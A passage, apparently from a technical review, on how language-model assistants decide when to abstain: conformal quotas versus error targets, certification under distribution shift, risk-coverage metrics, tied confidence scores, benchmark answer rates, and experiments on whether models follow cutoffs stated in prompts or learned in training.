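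They prove that a developer can require the miss to shrink in proportion to 1/√T without making the loss grow faster than in ordinary conformal prediction, but that any tighter requirement makes the loss grow faster. Their method uses the ordinary conformal cutoff and overrides it only when the running count is about to break the limit. For a quota, that would mean setting the cutoff at a percentile of past scores and overriding it only when coverage has drifted too far.

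None of this needs labels, because the developer always knows whether the assistant answered. Because the bound doesn't use labels, it guarantees nothing about accuracy, and an assistant with random confidence scores would satisfy it just as well.

Adjusting the cutoff can even make errors start sooner. If the cutoff is at 0.7 when the harder mix of questions begins, it falls by an average of 0.02 after each question and reaches 0.5 after about ten. The assistant then starts answering hard questions. It meets the developer's coverage target exactly, but its error rate rises to 30%, as in the earlier example.

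### Error targets need feedback on answers

The same telescoping argument works for an error target if the developer learns whether each answer was right. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each wrong answer raises the cutoff by 0.045, each right answer lowers it by 0.005 (but never below zero), and each abstention leaves it unchanged. Whatever the questions are, the number of wrong answers is then at most 10% of the answers given, plus 21. After 1,000 answers, the error rate is at most about 12%.

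Under this simple rule, a run of errors can push the cutoff above every score. The assistant then stops answering, so it gets no more feedback and the cutoff never comes down, even if the questions become easy again.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, a method that learns from feedback such as a thumbs up or down. ExAUL assigns a probability to each candidate cutoff and draws one at random for each question. A cutoff becomes less likely to be drawn if it leads to wrong answers or unnecessary abstentions. Because the choice is random, the assistant can keep trying more permissive cutoffs.

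The developer can learn about many cutoffs from each piece of feedback. If the assistant gives an answer with a score of 0.8 and the user marks it wrong, the assistant would also have given that wrong answer at every other cutoff up to 0.8. If the assistant abstains on that question, it would also have abstained at every cutoff above 0.8. ExAUL updates all of these cutoffs together, and its guarantee is about as strong as if the developer saw the right answer to every question.

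The excess of errors over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, even if an opponent chooses each question after watching the assistant's earlier behaviour. But the constants are large enough that, with 1,000 candidate cutoffs, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the excess to reach about 7.5% of all questions. An assistant with a 10% target could have an error rate of 17.5% if it answered everything, and about 24% if it answered half of the questions. A quota with a step of 0.05 can miss its coverage target by at most 0.07 percentage points over the same 30,000 questions.

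In experiments, ExAUL did better than its guarantee but didn't always meet the target. GPT-5.4 received 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and a harder dataset, Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four-fifths did. Across the mixtures and the two models tested, the rate stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, a difference that the overall target hid.

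The method also depends on honest and complete feedback. In these tests, the feedback came from a smaller model, which agreed with human judgments 91.69% of the time on a sample of about 4,300 answers. The disagreement rate of about 8% is nearly as large as the error rate ExAUL was meant to enforce. Real users may not rate every answer, and some will approve a wrong answer because it sounds right.

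### Certifying an error limit and a coverage floor

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who promises both to answer at least a share β of the new questions and to get at most a share α of those answers wrong. Yu and Liu's joint certificate covers this case when the questions stay the same. Liu, Qiao and colleagues ask what data the operator needs when the questions change. Their procedure either certifies that a cutoff meets both limits or refuses to certify one.

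The operator has labelled past questions and unlabelled new ones, and divides the past questions into groups before looking at the data. The procedure assumes that all questions within a group have become more or less common by the same factor. It uses part of each dataset to estimate the group weights, then tests each candidate cutoff in two ways.

The error test uses the remaining past questions. It computes a weighted total in which each released answer adds 1 − α if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right. To pass, an upper bound on the average must be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights. The coverage test uses the remaining new questions and needs neither labels nor weights. It counts how many questions pass the cutoff and requires a lower bound on their share to be at least β. Among the cutoffs that pass both tests, the procedure picks the one with the highest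 certified coverage. If no cutoff passes both, it refuses and reports which test failed.

The operator therefore pays for the error limit in labelled past data and for the coverage floor in unlabelled new data. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, the amounts needed are

labelled past questions ≈ β / (κs)²  
unlabelled new questions ≈ β / s²

Here, s is the gap between the coverage floor and the highest coverage the error limit allows, and κ is how far the risk of the last questions admitted exceeds the error limit.

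With an error limit of 20% on the harder mix, the assistant can answer all 40 easy questions and about 13 of the hard ones, so the highest possible coverage is 53.3%. Hard questions have a 50% chance of error, so κ is 0.3.

| Coverage floor | Gap s | Labelled past questions | Unlabelled new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8.3 points | 720 | 65 |
| 50% | 3.3 points | 5,000 | 450 |

The real data requirements are larger because of the missing constants, but the table shows how quickly they grow as the floor approaches the limit of what the assistant can do. No amount of data would justify certifying a floor of 55%.

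#### When the weights are unknown

The assumption about groups can't be dropped. Liu and colleagues consider an operator who knows only that no question has become more than B times as common, where B is at least 2. They set both the error limit and the coverage floor at 50%. However much data the operator collects, there is some situation in which the assistant could safely answer 75% of questions, but any procedure that rarely issues false certificates will refuse to issue one at least half the time.

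Suppose no two questions are ever alike. The operator knows which past answers were wrong and which questions are arriving now, but no question appears in both sets of data, so the operator can't tell whether traffic has moved towards questions the assistant gets right or ones it gets wrong. The operator can still check the coverage floor by measuring coverage directly on the new questions.

#### The audit

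Liu and colleagues tested their procedure and several alternatives in 1,024 simulated settings, and ran most settings 1,000 times. The last column of the table counts the settings where false certificates were too frequent to be explained by chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Method | Settings where it issued certificates | False certificates | Settings with too many |
|---|---|---|---|
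| Formal certificate, true weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal certificate, estimated group weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate without a coverage floor | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates, with no joint guarantee | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |

The three weaker methods were not designed to guarantee both limits under a shift. The theorem for weighted conformal prediction concerns set coverage, so the method's result doesn't contradict it, but the result shows that an operator can't use the theorem to justify promising both limits.

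The formal certificate was never wrong, but the procedure could rarely issue one with estimated weights. In one setting, the version with true weights succeeded every time with 16,384 data points, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Other differences between the two versions explain part of that gap. More groups also made certificates harder to issue. With about a million data points, the procedure issued one every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

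Using fewer groups requires less data but makes the assumption less believable, because a broad group is more likely to contain questions whose frequencies have changed by different amounts. When the researchers deliberately made the harder questions within each group more common, the procedure issued false certificates, and its output gave no sign that they were false.

#### From Wikipedia questions to news questions

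Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions, moving from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Kamath and colleagues had already found that confidence scores from SQuAD can mislead on other datasets. Before looking at any data, Liu's team set an error limit of 10% and a coverage floor of 60%. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the error test failed.

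The labels for the news questions later supported the refusals. To keep at most 10% of their answers wrong, Llama could have answered an estimated 5.0% of the questions and DeepSeek 20.9%. Even with an error limit of 20%, DeepSeek could have answered only 52.5%. The operator needed a better model or a less ambitious promise, and more calibration data would not have helped.

The plug-in method approved Llama in 99.9% of its runs, with an actual error rate of 27.8%. It approved DeepSeek only once, at a cutoff that released 61.4% of the answers, and 21.9% of those were wrong. A 60% quota for DeepSeek would therefore have met its coverage guarantee but given about twice as many wrong answers as the operator would accept.

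## What do question-answering experiments show about the two policies?

Experiments with question-answering models show that a confidence score can look useful under a quota and useless under an error target, or the other way round, because the two policies depend on different parts of the same risk-coverage curve. A developer with an 80% quota looks up the error rate at 80% coverage, while a developer with a 10% error target looks up the coverage at which 10% of answers are wrong.

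### Error at fixed coverage and coverage at fixed error

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports results for both policies, using small open models on two multiple-choice datasets. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions that require reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

The study compares three confidence scores. Average likelihood is the probability of the chosen option after averaging over its tokens. Total likelihood adds up the log-probabilities without averaging, which sometimes leads the model to choose a different option. Self-verification is the probability the model gives to "True" when it judges whether the answer chosen by average likelihood is correct. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B.

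| Dataset | Confidence score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
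| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Total likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, switching from average likelihood to self-verification lowers the error rate under an 80% quota from 36.9% to 27.1%. With a 10% error target, the same switch raises the share of questions the assistant answers from almost zero to 46.3%.

The improvement under the quota looks small because the model got only 60.2% of the questions right. At 80% coverage, even an ideal ranking would leave an error rate of 24.8%, and withholding answers at random would give 39.8%. Self-verification therefore achieves most of the possible reduction. The benefit is much clearer at 50% coverage, where an ideal ranking would leave no errors.

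The better score can also depend on which reading is used. On ARC-Challenge, total likelihood beats self-verification under an 80% quota, but self-verification allows more answers with a 10% error target. Some of total likelihood's advantage under the quota must come from choosing the right option more often, because its error rate of 23.5% is lower than any ranking of self-verification's answers could achieve.

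On TruthfulQA, self-verification lowered the error rate by 4.9 percentage points under an 80% quota but didn't help a developer with a 10% error target. Total likelihood did better on every measure and doesn't need a second pass through the model. With Phi-2, a smaller model, total likelihood had the highest error rate of the three scores at 80% coverage (52.1%). But with a 20% error target, it allowed the model to answer 12.6% of the questions, while the other two scores allowed about 1%.

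Coverage at a strict error target depends on the answers ranked most confident, so a few mistakes among them can change it a lot. A coverage of 0.4% is only a handful of answers. The error rate at 80% coverage is more stable because it averages over most of the dataset.

It is also easier to reproduce in practice, because setting a quota's cutoff doesn't require labels. The coverage figures assume that the developer finds the best cutoff for the test questions. Phalod, like Kamath and colleagues, could do this only because the test answers were already labelled.

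### Cutoffs that miss their error targets

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. These were TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). From each dataset, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing cutoffs and the other 150 for testing them.

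For each error target from 5% to 30%, the researchers chose the loosest cutoff that met the target on the calibration questions, without a safety margin. They then averaged the absolute differences between the targets and the error rates on the test questions.

One of the researchers' scores was semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten more times, a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. The researchers compared semantic entropy with a probe.

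On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked answers better than the probe (average AUROC of 0.826 vs. 0.801) but missed its error targets by more (8.4 percentage points vs. 6.1). On BioASQ, semantic entropy did better on both measures. On MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right, semantic entropy missed its targets by an average of 41.1 points and the probe by 49.1. These figures partly reflect the scoring method, which uses the model's overall error rate when no answer passes the cutoff.

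Strict error targets are hard to meet with semantic entropy because many answers tie at zero. Suppose 40 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 8 of them are wrong. The strictest cutoff that releases any answers releases all 40, so the error rate can't fall below 20%. If the calibration sample contains fewer errors in this group, the cutoff will appear to meet a 10% target but miss it on new questions. Under a 30% quota, the assistant would have to choose 30 of the 40 at random, and the expected error rate would still be 20%.

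The researchers saw this problem in Ministral 8B's answers to BioASQ questions. With the entropy-based scores, the error rate stayed above 15% at any useful level of coverage, and cutoffs tuned to strict targets let through far more errors than intended.

Combining semantic entropy with the probe can separate the tied answers. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, this cut the average miss from 21.5 points to 5.7, although AUROC rose only from 0.752 to 0.785. But for Qwen3-4B on BioASQ, the average miss rose from 19.7 points to 38.9.

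Small differences between these results could be due to chance. If a cutoff releases answers to half of the 150 test questions and the true error rate is 10%, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often compare confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area averages risk over all quotas, so researchers don't have to choose one. But it gives a 5% quota as much weight as an 80% one, even if nobody would deploy an assistant that answered only 5% of questions.

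The area also depends heavily on errors at the top of the confidence ranking. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and makes one mistake. If the mistake has the highest confidence, selective risk is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 10% after all ten, for an average of 29.3%. Moving the mistake to second place lowers the average to 19.3%. Moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers the average by only 1.1 percentage points.

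*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make a worse system look better. The next table gives an example with two assistants that each answer ten questions.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong answers in the ranking | 1st and 10th | 4th, 5th and 6th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
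| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Average selective risk | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| Average share of all questions answered wrongly | 11% | 18% |

Assistant A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but the usual area favours B.

Traub and colleagues recommend averaging the quantity in the last row, which they call generalised risk. It is the same error rate that conformal abstention limits. If a is the model's accuracy, the new area is

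(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The first term measures the harm from poor ranking, and the second is what would remain with an ideal ranking.

The formula helps when one model is more accurate but another ranks its answers better. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared several models and found that the most accurate one never had the best ranking on any of three datasets. With one of their methods, GPT-4.1 got 63.3% of MMLU questions right and had an AUROC of 0.620, while the smaller Ministral-3-3B got 34.2% right and had an AUROC of 0.719. The formula gives an area of 0.156 for GPT-4.1 and 0.280 for Ministral, so Ministral's better ranking doesn't make up for its lower accuracy. Under an 80% quota, at least 57% of Ministral's answers would be wrong, compared with about 37% of GPT-4.1's even if it withheld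 answers at random.

Traub and colleagues applied both areas to 13 confidence scores for image classifiers. The choice of area changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method did better on the usual area than a rival with higher accuracy and a better ranking, because the rival had made a few very confident errors. Many of those errors involved ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the area partly measured the quality of the labels. The study didn't test language models, but automatic grading also mislabels some of their answers.

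At any single quota, selective risk and generalised risk rank the scores in the same order, because generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, which is the same for every score. The areas under the two risk curves rank the scores differently only because they average over many quotas.

Neither area tests whether a cutoff will work on new data, because both depend only on the order of the scores within the test set. For example, in Phillips and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the area in excess of an ideal ranking from 0.094 to 0.046, but the average distance from the error target grew from 4.5 points to 7.7.

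Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure that depends on the scores' absolute values. With a cutoff of τ, each right answer released adds 1 − τ and each wrong answer withheld adds τ. The measure divides this total by the total that perfect scores would produce. On MMLU, six models' own probabilities averaged 0.90 for cutoffs below one third but 0.54 for cutoffs above two thirds. A probe achieved 0.91 and 0.80, so its advantage was mostly at high cutoffs.

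An assistant that answers nothing can still score well on this measure. If a model is right half of the time and the cutoff is 0.9, it scores 0.9 out of 1 by withholding every answer.

### Ties in stated confidence

When a model states its confidence in round numbers, a large share of its answers can be tied. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of mathematics problems. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers.

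GPT-5.2's stated confidence was 95 for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. To fill a quota below 68.4%, an assistant using Gemini's stated confidence would have to choose arbitrarily among the answers at 100. Its expected error rate would be 21% whether it answered 10% of questions or 60%, and no cutoff on stated confidence could meet an error target below 21%.

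A fixed cutoff treats answers with the same score alike, but this makes coverage change in large jumps as the cutoff moves. With Gemini's scores, even the strictest possible cutoff releases 68.4% of the answers.

These figures are averages over three datasets, and results may differ greatly between datasets. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, almost the same as its accuracy at 100. In a single dataset with those figures, AUROC could not be above about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79. A developer should therefore measure the ties on the assistant's own questions.

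Asking for confidence as a number from 0 to 20 improved the ratings of every model that Dai and Wang tested. They measured the share of the available information in a model's answers that its confidence captured, with 1 meaning all of it. This share rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse, and on a scale from 60 to 100 the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

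A second score can break the remaining ties. Shrivastava and colleagues added a small fraction of Llama 2's probability to GPT-4's stated confidence. Llama 2 was less accurate than GPT-4, but the same questions tended to be difficult for both models. With a weight of 0.001, the addition separates tied answers without reordering those whose stated confidences differ by a full percentage point. With the best weight, GPT-4's average accuracy over all quotas rose from 80.5% to 83.4%.

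Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. A quota based on stated confidence may therefore favour answers that the model is likely to stand by, even when they are wrong.

The quality of stated confidence also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 leading models on MMLU and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. A single curve for the whole dataset does not show this difference.

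### How often current models answer

Public benchmarks usually report how often each model answers and how often it is wrong, which gives one point on that model's risk-coverage curve. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It scores models from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test was new, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero.

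Scores have since risen substantially, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 but has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. This differs from selective risk because the denominator excludes right answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%.

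The published figures are enough to estimate coverage and selective risk for two of the models, if partial answers count as withheld.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5% | 4.5% | 63% | 7% |

Gemini's answers are much more reliable, but it answers far fewer questions. These figures don't determine which model would do better at the same coverage. If Claude withheld enough answers to reach 63% coverage, its error rate could be anywhere from 0%, if it withheld its wrong answers first, to 24%, if it withheld answers at random. To reach 90% coverage, Gemini would have to answer another 27 of every 100 questions. Its error rate would then be 5% if all 27 answers were right and 35% if all were wrong.

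Which model is better at these two points also depends on how much harm errors cause. If a right answer earns 1 point, Claude scores higher when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.54 points, and Gemini scores higher when it loses more. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in 2024 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the penalty for an error rose from 1 to 2, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth among eight models, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions, rose from fourth to first.

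The differences in coverage can be even larger. On Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic science questions, half of which had no correct option, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 68.6% of questions and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 1.1%. Astra was right on 54.0% of the questions it answered, and Sol on 29.1%. But if Sol had kept only as many answers as Astra gave, and an ideal ranking had put its right answers first, about 92% of those it kept would have been right. Sol's real ranking would be worse than this, and the benchmark doesn't measure it.

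Some benchmarks focus on questions a model shouldn't answer. According to *TIAR* (2026), AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing context or unknown answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers from multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered between 17% and 54% of these questions, depending on the dataset, and the Qwen models answered 90% to 100%. A high answer rate shows that a model needs a better rule for abstaining, but not whether its confidence would be good enough to base one on.

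A fair comparison of two abstention policies requires each to release the same number of answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* makes this comparison for open models told to answer only above a stated confidence. At a cutoff of 0.5, 84.9% of the answers the models chose to give were right, compared with 88.7% of an equal number picked by ranking the model's judgments of its own answers. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.7 to 10.8 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show which method chose better.

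## Can an assistant follow a threshold or a quota by itself?

A language model can follow a threshold stated in its prompt, but only loosely, and it can't keep a quota over all its traffic without outside help. In most of the systems described so far, software outside the model applies the rule. A developer can instead write the rule into the prompt or train the model to follow it. This is cheaper and works without access to token probabilities, but the model may answer far more or far fewer questions than the developer intended.

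### Stating the cutoff in the prompt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each benchmark question include the scoring rule described earlier and a confidence target, such as an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no single level of caution suits every penalty.

The paper uses the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that, at any target, abstains whenever its chance of being right is below that target. (The printed definition has "greater", evidently by mistake.) Such a model never has to report a probability. An evaluator tests for behavioral calibration by asking the same questions at several targets and checking the answers given at each one. At a target of 90%, at least 90% of the answers given should be right.

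### GPT-4o with a stated cutoff

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction in a four-phase experiment. The researchers rewrote 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA as multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer every question, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

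In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain, and its prompt included the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. That is a small gain in accuracy for withholding more than half of the answers. The rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 during calibration. If it ranked the test questions equally well, software that released the same number of answers, starting with the most confident, would have got at least 81% of them right. The software's advantage may be smaller, because Kumaran later measured AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.80 for GPT-4o and three other models. The prompt also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model another reason to abstain.

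Confidence from the first phase was a much better predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain than the question's difficulty or wording. The model behaved as if it had a soft cutoff at 77% confidence, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The fitted curve predicts that it would still abstain on about a quarter of questions at 100% confidence and answer about a fifth at 50%.

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activations researchers can change. The researchers calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed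 much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma's decisions to abstain therefore depended strongly on its confidence, but its confidence only weakly predicted which answers were right.

In the last phase, the prompt stated a cutoff between 0% and 100%. It asked GPT-4o to estimate silently its chance of being right, answer if that was above the cutoff, and otherwise choose an option that requested help from an "oracle". The model abstained more as the cutoff rose, but imprecisely. At 80% confidence, it was evenly split at a stated cutoff of about 46%, although a model following the rule exactly would have answered at any cutoff below 80%. The fitted relationship, in percentages, is roughly

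stated cutoff at an even split = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

Solving this for confidence gives the cutoff that GPT-4o applied in practice.

| Stated cutoff | Confidence at which GPT-4o was evenly split |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 96% |
| 90% | above 100% |

With a stated cutoff of 90%, GPT-4o would abstain more than half the time at any level of confidence. A developer who knew this curve could state a cutoff of 50% to get an effective cutoff of about 82%, but the model would still withhold about a quarter of its answers at 100% confidence and give about a fifth of those at 60%.

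Some of this imprecision may come from the measurement. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, while the prompt asked the model to use its own unspoken estimate. When they separately asked the models to describe their confidence in words, the replies correlated only weakly with the token probabilities, and both measures helped predict abstention.

### Penalties that barely change behaviour

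*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded much less to instructions. Its test, RiskEval, offered ten models 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. By the formula given earlier, the models' cutoff should have risen from 9% to 99% as the penalty increased. Instead, their abstention rates barely changed on any of the three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

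The models also stated their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if software had applied the right cutoff to those numbers. They report normalised utility, which is the average score divided by one plus the penalty. This equals

coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − cutoff)

The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

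| Model | Model decides | Software applies the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models did better when outside software applied the cutoff, even though the software used only what the models had already stated. But all ten still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The models were so overconfident that wrong answers passed cutoffs above 90%.

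On GPQA Diamond, where the models' confidence was more accurate, the outside cutoff raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to 0.007. On GSM8K, it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score. That model's answers were nearly always right, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%, so the software withheld many correct ones. An outside cutoff ensures the rule is applied, but it can't correct an inaccurate confidence score.

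### Why the two experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that a cutoff is easier to follow than a penalty. GPT-4o's prompt stated the cutoff, while the models in RiskEval had to work one out from the penalty. However, stating the cutoff isn't always enough. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cutoff reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a cutoff of 100%, where the model should always abstain, only 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%.

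Differences between models matter too. In the second phase, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models analysed. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. But model differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies included models from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next families.

The answer formats also differed. GPT-4o could abstain by choosing a numbered option, while RiskEval's models wrote free-form replies. RiskEval's prompt also included the instruction "Provide your best answer", even in the version with instructions to abstain when unsure, which may have encouraged the models to answer. None of these experiments gave the same model a cutoff and a penalty while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

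*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt of the same name that asks for the model's confidence, announces points for each outcome and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The researchers varied the points for one model, GPT-5 mini, on PopQA questions. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess to see whether the model had withheld a right answer. The table shows how the model responded to extreme changes in the points. The last column is the share of the model's right answers that it gave without being asked for a guess.

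| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Best cutoff | Selective risk | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| 1, −1, 40 | always abstain | 28.5% | 67.7% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |

Making the penalty 100 times larger had almost no effect, which agrees with RiskEval's results for the same model. Increasing the reward for abstaining had a much greater effect, but even when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer, the model still gave two-thirds of its right answers. A developer who wants a more cautious assistant may therefore have more success rewarding abstention than raising the penalty, but the points won't set a precise cutoff.

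### Whether the model withholds the right answers

A model that answers too many or too few questions might still choose well which ones to answer. Zong and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's choices under the full I-CALM prompt with those of software that ranked answers by stated confidence and released the same number.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk with I-CALM | Selective risk with outside ranking |
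|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Outside ranking did better for GPT-5 mini, I-CALM did better for Llama, and the difference for Gemini was small. The paper measures how much more often the models abstained on wrong answers than on right ones, and reports that I-CALM improved this gap by an average of 28.7%. The gap fell by about 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by about 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

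Coverage was much harder to predict. With only an instruction to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini answered 70.4% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29.0% and Llama 0.2%.

A model's decision to abstain can also depend on something other than how likely its answer is to be right. In Kumaran's later study, four models without extended reasoning answered each question, then decided whether to show the answer to a user. They abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. In the Gemma models, internal activations recorded just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Newer reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern in their stated confidence.

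### Training a model to abstain

Training can make a model more cautious without teaching it to follow different cutoffs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions with stated cutoffs of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The paper compared the trained model with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that estimates whether a proposed answer is right. Software releases the answer if this estimate is above the cutoff. The table shows average results at two new cutoffs, 0.65 and 0.85.

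| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the cutoff in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Model trained at all three cutoffs | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Selector with an outside cutoff | 30.9% | 14.5% |

When the cutoff rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the trained model's coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points, while the selector's fell by about 20. Coverage changed by 2.2 points in another version trained with a fixed penalty for errors, whatever the prompt said. Making the reward depend on the stated cutoff therefore gave the developer no visible extra control.

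The training method may explain part of this. It samples several responses to a question and rewards each one relative to the others. If every response is an answer, a higher cutoff lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and the comparison between them doesn't change. The model therefore learns about the cutoff only from questions where some responses answer and others abstain.

The selector had the advantage of more training data (2,000 questions instead of 504), although each of its training runs took less time. Outside enforcement also worked badly with a poorer score. Using the original model's calibrated confidence, the software released 40.2% of answers at a cutoff of 0.65 but only two of 2,000 at 0.85.

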